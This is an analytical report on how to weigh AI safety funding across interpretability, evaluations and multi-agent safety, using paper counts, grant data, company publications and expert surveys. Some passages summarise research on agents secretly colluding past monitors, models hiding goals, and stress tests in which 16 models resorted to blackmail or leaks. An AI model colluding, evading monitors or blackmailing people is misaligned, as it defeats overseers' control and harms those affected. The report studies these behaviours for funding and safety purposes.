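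ETO's clusters are particularly likely to miss young research areas. According to the *Documentation* for the clusters, ETO forms them without papers less than 1,000 days old, then adds each new paper to the existing cluster it is most strongly connected to. The last full regrouping was in December 2025, so papers published after about March 2023 could not form a cluster of their own, however many there were. Much of the research on groups of language-model agents is more recent than that. A funder who found no multi-agent safety cluster could therefore conclude very little about how much of this research exists.

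### One paper in three counts

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) test whether a monitor can catch AI agents that secretly work together. In one of their environments, agents playing blackjack share information about the cards through public signals. A language model that reads the transcript cannot reliably tell these games from honest ones unless it has seen examples of the signals. The researchers therefore train probes on each agent's internal activity and combine the scores across the group.

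The paper that introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for evaluating ways to detect collusion, uses interpretability to study multi-agent safety. Someone counting papers could reasonably put it under interpretability, evaluations or multi-agent work.

A language model using the tracker's labels would have to choose one for the paper. The title includes both interpretability and multi-agent safety, and the tracker also has labels for monitoring and for scheming and deception. Filing the paper under interpretability would increase that area's paper count by 0.15%, compared with 2.2% for multi-agent safety.

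A keyword search could count the paper twice or not at all. A search for "interpretability" alone would find it. The title and abstract contain "probes" but not "probing", "mechanistic interpretability" or "sparse autoencoders", so the corrected search would find it only if the search engine treats "probes" and "probing" as the same word. A search for "multi-agent collusion" would find the paper, but one for "multi-agent safety" would miss it, because neither the title nor the abstract contains "safety". The compiler was still right to correct the search, because the correction removed a very large number of irrelevant papers and only a few like this one.

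In the Map of Science, the paper's place would depend on its links to other work. It cites research on hidden messages, price-fixing by algorithms, statistical testing and probes that detect lying. Because it dates from 2026, it would join an existing cluster on whichever subject it was most strongly linked to. Toner and Acharya's procedure would then count it only if that whole cluster passed their screening.

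Two papers on the same problem can end up in different areas. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) examines the same kind of probe and responds directly to NARCBench. Its subtitle mentions "evaluating multi-agent collusion monitors", and its title does not include "interpretability". A classifier could easily label it as monitoring and the paper by Rose and colleagues as interpretability.

### How the categories change the answer

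Counts of the whole field differ even more than counts of its parts. ETO also has a classifier that identifies safety articles individually, using a deliberately broad definition of safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total at about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or around 2% of AI research, and warns that the classifier sometimes includes articles by mistake. That is 19 times the tracker's total, even though the tracker covers a longer period. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the field's prominent subjects, while the tracker doesn't count fairness as safety.

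The choice of keywords similarly affects which clusters a search finds. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a search of the map for "trustworthy AI", using terms from the US standards agency NIST. It found 18 clusters with 29,858 articles from the previous five years, nearly twice as many as Toner and Acharya found for their three areas. One of the main subjects was privacy, which Toner and Acharya had not searched for.

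For these three areas, the most important choice is what to count as an evaluation. The tracker's label covers only dangerous capabilities, but evaluations also include tests of how a model tends to behave. Much red-teaming arguably counts too, because it tests what a model will do under attack. Arb Research goes further and lists attacks on current models among its evaluation agendas. The next table regroups the tracker's labels.

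| What counts as evaluations | Interpretability | Evaluations | Multi-agent safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities only | 657 | 55 | 45 |
| Red-teaming added | 657 | 341 | 45 |
| Scheming and deception, and control, added as well | 657 | 384 | 45 |
| Adversarial robustness added as well | 657 | 682 | 45 |

Evaluations look almost as neglected as multi-agent safety in the first row, but are the largest of the three areas in the last. The last row overcounts evaluations, since many papers on adversarial robustness propose defences rather than tests, but adding red-teaming alone makes the evaluations count six times as large. If paper counts were proportional to resources and returns were logarithmic, including red-teaming would cut the estimated marginal return of evaluations to a sixth.

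The right grouping depends on what the grant would pay for. Someone who wants to fund tests of whether a model could help build a weapon should compare that work with the 55 papers on dangerous capabilities, because research on getting chatbots to swear adds almost nothing to such tests. For general methods of testing models, the count of 341 papers is a better starting point. Whichever count is used, the estimate of importance has to cover the same set of problems.

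The tracker also splits testing across several labels but gives interpretability only one. If probes, sparse autoencoders and reverse engineering had separate labels, each would look smaller than interpretability does now, and some might look neglected.

The count for multi-agent safety could grow just as easily. If only 2% of the tracker's other 2,283 safety papers also concerned groups of agents, including them would double it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses a broader category, "Multi-Agent and Agentic Safety", which includes the risks of a single agent acting alone. A paper about one coding agent that deletes its user's files would count towards the same total as a paper on collusion between agents. A funder who used that total to measure work on multi-agent safety would underestimate how neglected the area is.

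### What the counts leave out

The tracker includes only papers that the main conferences accepted. Its compilers say that a large part of AI safety research appears elsewhere, in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. The arXiv search found 3,813 safety papers in 2025, about five times the tracker's 744. This gives a rough idea of how much the tracker leaves out, but the definitions differ and conferences may later accept some of the preprints.

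Counts based on preprints are incomplete too. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that started from about 350 known papers. The compiler collected around 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and Claude, a language model, confidently classified about 3,000 of those as AI safety papers. The database now has close to 4,000. The compiler warns that this method favours subjects close to the original 350 papers and under-represents blog posts and anything else that isn't on arXiv.

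Readers soon found gaps in the database's coverage of interpretability. It had nothing from *Distill*, an online journal that published influential early work on the insides of neural networks. It also lacked two papers from *Transformer Circuits*, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. One reader said the site's monthly updates also contain useful results. The compiler had not found a systematic way to collect forum posts, which several readers considered an important part of the field.

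Counts of conference papers probably understate work on evaluations more than work on interpretability. Evaluators often write for a company or government that has to decide about a particular model, and a conference paper months later is of little use for that decision. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in bears on both evaluations and multi-agent safety, but a count of conference papers omits it because it came out as a report.

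Every count of papers omits work that companies never release. ETO's *Documentation* for the map says that ETO cannot know how much unpublished research exists or how different the map would look with it. This gap matters most for tests of unreleased models, which outsiders often cannot run. A funder who sees few papers on such tests could pay for work that several companies have already done privately.

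The map also leaves out articles published only in journals based in China. Toner and Acharya tried Chinese translations of their keywords and found no further clusters, which suggests the gap was small for their subjects in 2022. They did not check evaluations or multi-agent safety.

The work missing from these counts probably makes evaluations look more neglected than they are. The effect on multi-agent safety is harder to guess. Economists and security researchers publish relevant studies at venues that the conference counts don't cover, but companies had little reason to study large groups of agents until they began deploying them.

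## Where does the money go, and would the work happen without a grant?

The 2026 dataset that contains the arXiv paper counts also records who has funded AI safety. It lists $763.6 million in itemised grants, which are meant to be payments of a stated sum to a named recipient. Evaluations received $96.7 million of this, 93 times as much as interpretability, which received about $1 million. Much of that gap comes from how the compiler classified the funding.

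Even accurate totals would not show whether the work needed a grant. AI companies already pay for a lot of interpretability and evaluations, and a study of their papers suggests they are less likely to pay for multi-agent safety.

### What the dataset counts

| Subject | Itemised grants |
|---|---|
| Field-building (fellowships, regranting funds and similar support) | $326.1 million |
| Evaluations | $96.7 million |
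| Interpretability | $1.0 million |
| All other subjects, including governance | $256.2 million |
| No single subject | $83.6 million |

Governments provide 44% of the money. The largest sources are Open Philanthropy with $177 million, Britain's AI Security Institute with $159 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $144 million.

The dataset has only 79 entries, averaging $9.7 million each, so they are much coarser than "itemised" suggests. Some are government budgets announced for whole programmes, and the money may not have been spent yet. The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the sum of its yearly totals, so many small grants are probably combined into large entries. Timaeus, an interpretability group, received $619,000 from that fund over 2024 and 2025, equal to 60% of the dataset's figure for interpretability.

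The compiler's write-up gives no dollar figure for multi-agent safety, and the 20 funders it covers do not include the Cooperative AI Foundation, which specialises in the subject. Grants to three recipients show that the true figure is well above zero. ACS Research received $770,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund over the same two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave the University of Oxford £166,370 to help set up a laboratory for multi-agent machine learning, and the grant paid for the laboratory's first postdoctoral researcher. The foundation also gave Harvard $213,707 for AI that supports people in humanitarian negotiations, though a strict definition of multi-agent safety might exclude that project.

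Together these come to about $1.2 million, slightly more than the dataset's total for interpretability. The joint multi-agent call of June 2026, worth up to $10 million, is about eight times as large.

Trace, a newer database from the funding platform Manifund, covers more than 4,500 grants since 2003, worth $2.8 billion in total. It is better for finding a particular grant, but not necessarily for estimating an area's total funding. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject tags, that these tags may be wrong, and that some funders' totals are guesses.

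Adding up spending across funders can also count the same dollar twice. The US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme on safe learning systems, for example, included $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The dataset marks this overlap, but someone adding up the funders' announcements could easily miss it.

### Is interpretability 37 times ahead of its money?

The compiler claims that interpretability's papers run about 37 times ahead of its funding. The calculation compares an area's papers with the number it would have produced at the average rate per dollar:

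gap = papers ÷ (average papers per dollar × dollars for the area)

The arXiv search found 1,223 interpretability papers from 2020 to 2025. Dividing by interpretability's $1.04 million in funding gives 1,176 papers per $1 million. The compiler doesn't state the average for all areas, but a 36.9-fold gap implies about 32 papers per $1 million. At that rate, interpretability's funding would have produced about 33 papers.

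The average is probably too high, because the separate topic searches overlap. The dataset's combined search found 7,672 safety papers from 2021 to 2025, or about 10 per $1 million of itemised grants. Using that average for the same years triples the gap to 114, even with the funding figures unchanged.

The funding figure is the bigger problem. Interpretability would have exactly the average number of papers per $1 million if it had received $38 million instead of $1 million. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised more than that in a single $50 million round of venture funding. The compiler keeps such investments separate from grants because investors expect a return. That makes sense in a record of philanthropy, but researchers paid by investors can write papers too. Adding Goodfire's $50 million cuts interpretability to 24 papers per $1 million, which is below average. But this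 overcorrects, because a start-up spends such a sum over several years and much of it will have come too late to pay for these papers.

Company teams close the gap even without Goodfire. A 2023 estimate put the full cost of a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $600,000 a year. At that rate, $38 million would pay for 64 researchers for a year. McAleese counts 122 full-time equivalents in interpretability in 2025 alone, or 82 without Anthropic. Some of them cost less than $600,000, but the papers cover six years, not just one.

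General support is missing as well, because when a foundation gives money to an organisation that does several kinds of research, the grant record won't show how much, if any, is spent on interpretability.

### How much has gone to evaluations?

The budgets of four government bodies make up about $76 million of the $96.7 million total for evaluations. The dataset counts $36.5 million for Canada's AI safety institute, $19.7 million for Australia's, $10 million for America's and $9.8 million for the European Union's AI Office.

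These bodies do more than test models. Canada's national safety programme, for instance, has funded ten research projects (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The Canadian funding figure covers five years and the Australian one four, so comparing them with a foundation's spending in a single year would greatly exaggerate their size.

Britain's institute tests companies' models with its own staff, but the compiler listed under field-building the £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. If Canada's budget belongs under evaluations, so does Britain's. The table shows the total under different rules.

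| What counts as money for evaluations | Total |
|---|---|
| The dataset's own choice | $96.7 million |
| Without the four government bodies | $20.7 million |
| Also with Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for benchmarks | about $44 million |
| The dataset's choice plus the British taskforce | about $222 million |

Some of the remaining $20.7 million belongs partly to other areas. It includes $9.2 million from the AI Safety Fund, which is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a project on decentralised oversight of networks of agents, which is multi-agent safety, and another on monitors that detect scheming by AI agents.

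The number of papers per dollar is uncertain for the same reasons. The conference tracker lists 55 papers on dangerous capabilities, or 341 if red-teaming is included. Dividing the lower count by $96.7 million gives 0.6 papers per $1 million, and dividing the higher count by $20.7 million gives 16. A funder could use the first figure to argue that evaluations research has more money than it can use, and the second to argue that it is short of money.

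Even a perfectly measured ratio of papers to grants would not show whether an area needs more funding. If an area has many papers and few grants, its researchers might be short of money, which is a reason to give, or someone else might already be paying them, which is a reason not to.

### Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024

The third row of the table comes from Open Philanthropy's own account, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). The funder reported committing roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024. About $25 million went to benchmarks for the capabilities of AI agents. The dataset lists only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations.

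Single grants from that programme show how much is missing. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,937,000 for Stanford University to develop a test of agents' hacking abilities. It also recommended $1,052,500 for the Algorithmic Research Group to measure how well agents can speed up AI research (Open Philanthropy, 2024).

An analyst who went through the funder's public database in autumn 2024 got a different picture from Berger's.

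| Source | All technical safety | Evaluations and benchmarks | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public database, about two months before the end of the year | $28 million | $19 million | $9 million |
| Berger's account of the full year | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

The analyst classified most grants by name and concluded that funding for everything except evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022. That implies this funding was roughly $45 million in 2022. If it was $25 million in 2024, the fall was closer to 45%. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff had pointed out that the website did not yet show every grant approved in 2024, so comparing that year with earlier ones was unfair.

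The database has since become less useful for this purpose. Berger says it generally omits grants that Open Philanthropy recommends to donors other than its main funder, Good Ventures. Those donors provided about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all its causes.

Evaluations was the largest technical area that year in both accounts. The analyst worried that the money would help people learn when dangerous systems had arrived but would not help make them safe. The staff member replied that clear evidence of what models can do, and of how fast they are improving, may persuade people to pay for safeguards. If so, the value of a benchmark depends on whether companies and governments act on its results. Berger reports that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks.

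### What companies publish

Companies are the most likely alternative source of money for much of this research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They wanted to help outside funders avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway.

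The 80 papers on developing AI safely came from the three companies' websites and from an arXiv search for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. Each paper was put in the single category that fitted best, based on its title and abstract.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
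| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Six smaller categories | 11 | 14% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |

One of the smaller categories, controlling untrusted AIs, also had no papers.

The search missed some relevant work. When Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the study in *IAPS*, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team commented that it had left out about half of the team's output. He listed three papers and two blog posts, plus two more papers that would count under a broad definition. One of the study's authors replied that these had no keyword in the title and no link on the company's website, and declined to add them by hand because that would treat the companies inconsistently.

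Including all seven would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 30%, which doesn't change the main finding. The complaint matters more for multi-agent safety, where including a few missed papers would mean finding some work instead of none. Delaney and colleagues name work that their search missed. Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research and had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for how agents cooperate, but the title "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search keywords.

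Stein-Perlman calls counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and leaves out useful work in other forms. Missing unpublished work is a particular problem here, because a funder wants to know everything that companies do.

### Why companies might leave multi-agent safety to others

For this reason, Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations, or make its products more useful.

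Few customers notice progress in *interpretability*, but it impresses the technical staff that companies want to hire. Regulation could strengthen or weaken companies' incentive to do this work. Rules that require companies to explain an AI's decisions would reward those that understand their models, but good interpretability tools could also encourage governments to pass such rules. The benefit to products is indirect but potentially large, since engineers can more easily improve a system they understand.

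Companies have stronger commercial reasons to fund *evaluations*. A company can use good results to reassure customers, and governments increasingly demand tests. Evaluators also have to get the best performance they can out of a model, which may teach the company how to make it more capable. But a company that designs its own tests has a reason to make them easy to pass. Paying an outside evaluator only partly solves this, because the evaluator may want to be hired again. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should support evaluations no matter how much companies spend on them.

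Independent tests are an important exception to the usual rule about neglected work. Repeating a measurement adds little if the first one is accurate, but an independent test has value because the company did not design it.

Companies have weaker incentives to work on *multi-agent safety*. If trading agents from four companies together set off a market crash, it may be unclear which company to blame, so none has much of its reputation at stake. The same uncertainty would make it hard for regulators to write rules. Developers might also need to test their systems together, which could expose trade secrets or raise competition concerns. The main incentive to do the work is that customers will want agents that can deal with other agents. Delaney and colleagues expected company interest to grow for this reason, but thought the problem of blame might remain. They concluded that multi-agent safety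 might progress slowly without outside money.

The argument is convincing for agents with different owners, but much weaker when one company runs the whole group. The agents on the unauthorised message board in July 2026 were all OpenAI's, so nobody had to work out which developer was responsible. A company has good reason to prevent that kind of failure itself. An outside funder would probably add more by funding research on agents that belong to rival firms or to many separate customers.

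The study's forecasts deserve some caution. "Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise harmful to study them. Delaney and colleagues grouped this work with multi-agent safety as research that companies had little reason to do. They said Anthropic might continue it anyway, and it did. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study in which investigators had to find a goal hidden in a model, and in June 2025 it reported that 16 models had resorted to blackmail or leaks in stress tests. Researchers' values can evidently outweigh a company's incentives, at least for a while.

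Google DeepMind has also become more active in multi-agent safety since the study. It published one of the papers that inspired the June 2026 joint call and is one of the call's partners. This is too little evidence to estimate how much companies now spend, but the zero in the table is out of date. The call also gives companies' money to outside researchers, which a count of papers by company authors would miss.

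An area that gets little interest from companies may still get funding from elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers on designing AI systems that are safe from the start, but noted that ARIA was putting £59 million into one version of the idea.

### When a grant replaces other money

A grant causes *displacement* when it replaces money that would have come anyway. The cost depends on what the other payer does with the money it saves. Suppose a project would do *V* units of good, and there is a chance *p* that someone else would have paid for it. If the other payer would use the saved money to do *W* units of good, the expected impact of the grant is

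(1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × *W*

The first part is the chance that the grant makes the project happen, multiplied by the project's value. The second part is the good that the other funder can do with the money it no longer needs to spend on the project.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an interpretability project would do 10 units of good and has a 60% chance of getting money elsewhere. A multi-agent project of the same cost would do 6 units and has a 10% chance.

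| Project and alternative payer | Good from the saved money | Impact of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, a company that would spend the money on advertising | 0 | 4.0 |
| Interpretability, a foundation that would fund another safety project | 8 | 8.8 |
| Multi-agent safety, a company that would spend the money on advertising | 0 | 5.4 |

If a company would otherwise pay for the interpretability project, a grant would only save the company money, and the multi-agent project is the better choice. If another foundation would otherwise pay and has good projects waiting, the interpretability project is a much better choice, even though it is just as likely to go ahead without the grant, because the grant frees the foundation's money for those other projects. Funders with similar aims therefore lose less by displacing each other than it may seem, as long as the displaced funder has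 somewhere useful to put its money.

Nobody observes *p* directly. The company study helps estimate one part of it by suggesting which subjects a company would fund for its own reasons, but it is less informative about universities or other foundations. An applicant knows more about its other funding options but has a reason to understate them.

If a company would have paid for an evaluation of its own model, a foundation's grant displaces the company's money but may produce a more trustworthy test, because the test is independent. The two tests count as different projects in the formula. If the company-funded test is worth 4 units and the independent one 10, the grant adds 6 units even if the company was certain to fund its own test.

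### How much money can an area absorb?

A funder may be unable to spend much in an area even when few others would fund it. Berger thinks, in retrospect, that Open Philanthropy's $50 million for technical safety in 2024 was too little. One reason for the low figure was disappointment with the results of earlier grants, and he believes the funder was slow to see that more capable models had made technical research more rewarding. The other was difficulty hiring senior people. Open Philanthropy failed to find an experienced technical grantmaker outside the organization and gave the job to an existing staff member in late 2024.

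The team then made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS. So the field could take in about three times as much money within a year once a funder had the staff and the will to spend it. These figures don't measure how much good the additional $100 million did.

The field can add junior researchers more easily than experienced ones. Research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, according to a review of hiring in the field from April that year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Employers struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise newcomers, so they look for people who can already work without supervision. Paying for more fellowships could therefore just increase the number of junior researchers looking for jobs.

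Suppose an area has five senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors, and a junior costs $200,000 a year. The area can use $4 million a year for junior staff. If a funder offers $10 million a year, the other $6 million will go unspent or pay for juniors whom nobody has time to supervise. If five of the 20 juniors can supervise others after two years, the area can then use $8 million a year. A promise of steady, growing support would do more here than one large payment.

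This is a practical concern in multi-agent safety because the field is so small. If the joint call pays out its full $10 million over two years, and a researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads, it will support 20 people. McAleese counted 11 full-time equivalents in the whole field in 2025. His count leaves out many academics, some of whom can move into the field from game theory or economics. But the research on scientists who change subject suggests that they may need time to become productive.

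A lack of computing can also limit research. In one comparison of tax returns, total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then a mostly theoretical group, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on models. Computing is only one possible reason for the difference, but a funder who budgets only for salaries could leave an experimental group unable to do its work. Funders can fix a shortage of computing more easily than a shortage of mentors, because they can buy computing.

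A grant often can't buy access to models. An evaluator can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, however large the grant. Interpretability is less restricted because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, researchers can improve its methods without using the largest models. Multi-agent researchers can build simulations cheaply, as *Colosseum* did for about $2,000, but they need records from companies to learn how agents behave in real use. Before making a large grant for a study of real use, a funder could ask the applicant for written agreement from the company that holds the records.

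## Which areas do experts rate as worth funding?

Several groups have asked experts which research on AI risks should come first. In the most detailed survey, experts gave high scores to evaluations and multi-agent safety and very mixed scores to interpretability. But most topics had only a handful of raters, who had chosen those topics as their own fields.

### The 2025 survey

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written papers chosen as examples of each sub-area, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 43 who gave personal details, about half worked at universities and most of the rest at companies or non-profits.

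Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise, then rated their agreement with two statements for each sub-area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

- *Importance:* solving the sub-area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
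- *Tractability:* an additional $10 million or so, spent on the sub-area over the next two years, would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on those challenges.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average answers to get a *promise score* that can range from 1 to 25. They left out 29 sub-areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question. One was testing whether models can do AI research themselves, so its absence from the ranking isn't evidence of how experts would have scored it.

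The table shows some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluations** | | | |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
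| Methods and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
| **Multi-agent safety** | | | |
| Metrics and evaluations | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Collusion | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 16.83 |
| Network effects | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 16.61 |
| **Interpretability** | | | |
| Validating and applying methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Drawing out what a model knows | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
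| Theoretical foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.57 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

Evaluations has an average score of 17.8, multi-agent safety 17.5 and interpretability 13.5, across all the scored sub-areas in the matching categories. Forecasting which new abilities models will gain as they grow is outside all three areas but got the highest score, 21.25.

Interpretability topics have by far the widest spread of scores. Checking whether interpretability methods work, and applying them, scored about as well as most multi-agent topics. Feature and circuit analysis, which looks for the concepts inside a model and the components that process them, came 60th out of 76.

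The seven people who rated this work's importance disagreed sharply, which its low average does not show. Only two sets of answers fit the published average and variance: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. In both, most raters thought the work important, two or three thought it was not, and nobody was neutral. A funder who sided with the majority would rank it much higher than 60th.

### Where the categories end

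All six sub-areas in the "multi-agent interactions" category ranked in the top 30, but two multi-agent sub-areas outside it ranked lower. Getting agents to reward one another for cooperating came 56th, and "mechanism design and multi-agent communication", which covers designing rules and incentives that lead agents to cooperate, came 64th. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, a summary from the think tank that published the study, reports that all multi-agent research areas ranked in the top 30, which is true only of the sub-areas in that category.

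Interpretability, by contrast, is missing two of its better-scoring topics, which are filed under other areas: the mechanisms behind language models' reasoning (17.5) and changes to training that make models easier to interpret (15.2). If all four topics move to the areas where they arguably belong, the multi-agent average falls to 15.7 and the interpretability average rises to 14.2, which removes more than half of the gap.

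The survey's list of the 15 most promising sub-areas also contains a small error. Each was supposed to average at least 4 on both questions, but the work on models' reasoning averages 3.5 on tractability, and unexpected behaviour in groups of agents averages 3.86.

### How much one answer can change

Three people rated the importance of CBRN evaluations. Their average of 4.67 means that two answered 5 and one answered 4. If one of them had answered one point lower, the sub-area's promise score would have dropped from 20.22 to about 18.8, moving it from second place to fifth. If one tractability rating had also been a point lower, the score would have been 17.3, putting it in 14th place.

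Sixteen experts rated hidden capabilities, so the same one-point change in one rater's importance rating would move its score by less than 0.3. Its score of 18.59 is therefore more reliable than the 20.22 for CBRN evaluations.

The published variances allow a rough estimate of the margin of error for a few sub-areas. If the raters were a random sample and their answers to the two questions were independent, the scores for multi-agent security (18.3) and for validating interpretability methods (17.5) would each have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between them is too small to be meaningful. Even with a standard error of about 2.9, feature and circuit analysis probably ranks below both, but seven raters are too few to be sure.

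### Experts rating their own fields

The raters were not a random sample. They chose which categories to rate, which kept them from guessing about subjects they didn't know, but it also meant that different people rated different areas and nobody had to compare all three. Someone who has spent years on multi-agent security presumably thinks it matters, and because responses were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favoured their own work.

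Multi-agent topics averaged 17.5 and interpretability averaged 13.5. The whole gap could come from multi-agent raters being more generous than interpretability raters by half a point on each question. No multi-agent sub-area had more than seven raters, so a few enthusiasts could produce a difference of that size.

Self-selection doesn't always raise scores, however. The people who chose the interpretability category gave two of its central research topics some of the lower scores in the survey. Experts may be harder on a field whose disappointing results they know well than on a newer field that has had less time to produce any. If so, the survey would favour multi-agent safety for reasons unrelated to what a grant would achieve.

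### What the promise score measures

The two-year horizon puts slow research at a disadvantage. Respondents gave research on the mechanisms of models' reasoning 5 out of 5 for importance but only 3.5 for tractability, and research on drawing out what a model knows had a similar gap. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions have this effect, and suggest larger programmes lasting several years for long-term topics. A funder who can commit money for ten years should therefore consider the importance scores separately from tractability. Feature and circuit analysis would still rank low, because it also scored low on importance.

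The survey had no question about neglectedness, one of the three factors in the usual formula for marginal return. The tractability question partly makes up for this because it is about an *additional* $10 million. A careful rater would therefore give a lower score to a topic where other funders had already paid for the best projects, but nobody knows how many raters did this.

That uncertainty matters a lot when combining the ratings with the counts. Multi-agent safety is rated slightly below evaluations, but dividing each area's average score by McAleese's headcount makes it look about nine times as attractive. If the raters had already allowed for crowding, this would count crowding twice.

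The $10 million also applies to each sub-area separately. Funding all six multi-agent sub-areas at that level would cost $60 million, six times the amount of the June 2026 joint call, and they would compete for the same few senior researchers.

A score of 18 also doesn't mean that a topic is twice as valuable as one that scores 9, because the answers measure how strongly raters agree, not how much harm the research would prevent. A rater could strongly agree that two topics would significantly reduce severe harm, even if one might save a few hundred lives and the other several million. The highest score in the survey is less than five times the lowest, but the real differences in value could be far larger.

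Research can also do harm, and raters weren't asked to subtract that harm when scoring importance. One respondent worried that work on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked topic, would help developers build dangerous systems and so cancel out its safety benefits.

### A forecast from 2020

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, did try to allow for such harm when he scored ten research areas in 2020. He rated each out of 10 on how much it would help prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, assuming that anyone could use the results for any purpose. He also rated how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and deliberately did not defer to other researchers.

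| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Critch didn't combine his scores, but if you multiply helpfulness by neglect, the ranking depends on the year. Interpretability ties for first among the ten areas in 2015, comes second in 2020 and drops to joint fifth in 2030, although its helpfulness score doesn't fall.

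He expected companies to pay for interpretability because developers can build products faster when they understand their own systems. Much of that has happened, with companies running their own interpretability teams and investors funding Goodfire.

But Critch defined neglect as too little technical progress compared with what is needed, which he warned is different from a lack of "buzz". On that definition, his forecast looks less secure. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written by a team of interpretability researchers, reports their disappointment with the progress of the field's most ambitious work, including their own. A funder who measured neglect in dollars would miss areas that have plenty of money but too little technical progress.

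Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together by rewarding them for what they achieve. Critch thought it would most likely help companies run fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might endanger people, so he gave it only 2 for helpfulness. Companies now run such fleets, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, but it is less clear how much multi-agent reinforcement learning contributed to this. The language models in *Colosseum*, for example, coordinate by sending one another messages.

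Critch believed that most of the existential risk from AI would come from the complicated behaviour of many interacting systems, so his 2 is not a low score for multi-agent *safety*. He saw some promise in teaching separately trained agents to cooperate, since that could prevent destructive conflicts, but feared that the same skill would help machines collude and shut people out. He also thought interpretability might help most by letting rival institutions inspect each other's AI systems and trust one another enough to make agreements. That would make some interpretability research a contribution to multi-agent safety.

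Critch's table has no row for evaluations, the area with the highest average rating in the 2025 survey. He included only topics that already had groups of researchers publishing on them, so funders could not use his table to find a field that barely existed. The 2025 survey has a milder version of this problem, since respondents named 16 research directions that its 105 sub-areas did not cover.

### Lists without rankings

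Most other exercises list priorities without ranking them. FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports that the people it interviewed were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, evaluations that test models from the outside, and governance. The two groups of experts were different, and being excited about a field is not the same as thinking that $10 million would advance it within two years, so the results don't show that experts lost faith in mechanistic interpretability within a year.

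*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference that April. A committee of eight drafted it from existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and more than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented on it. The final version groups research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release, but does not score these areas.

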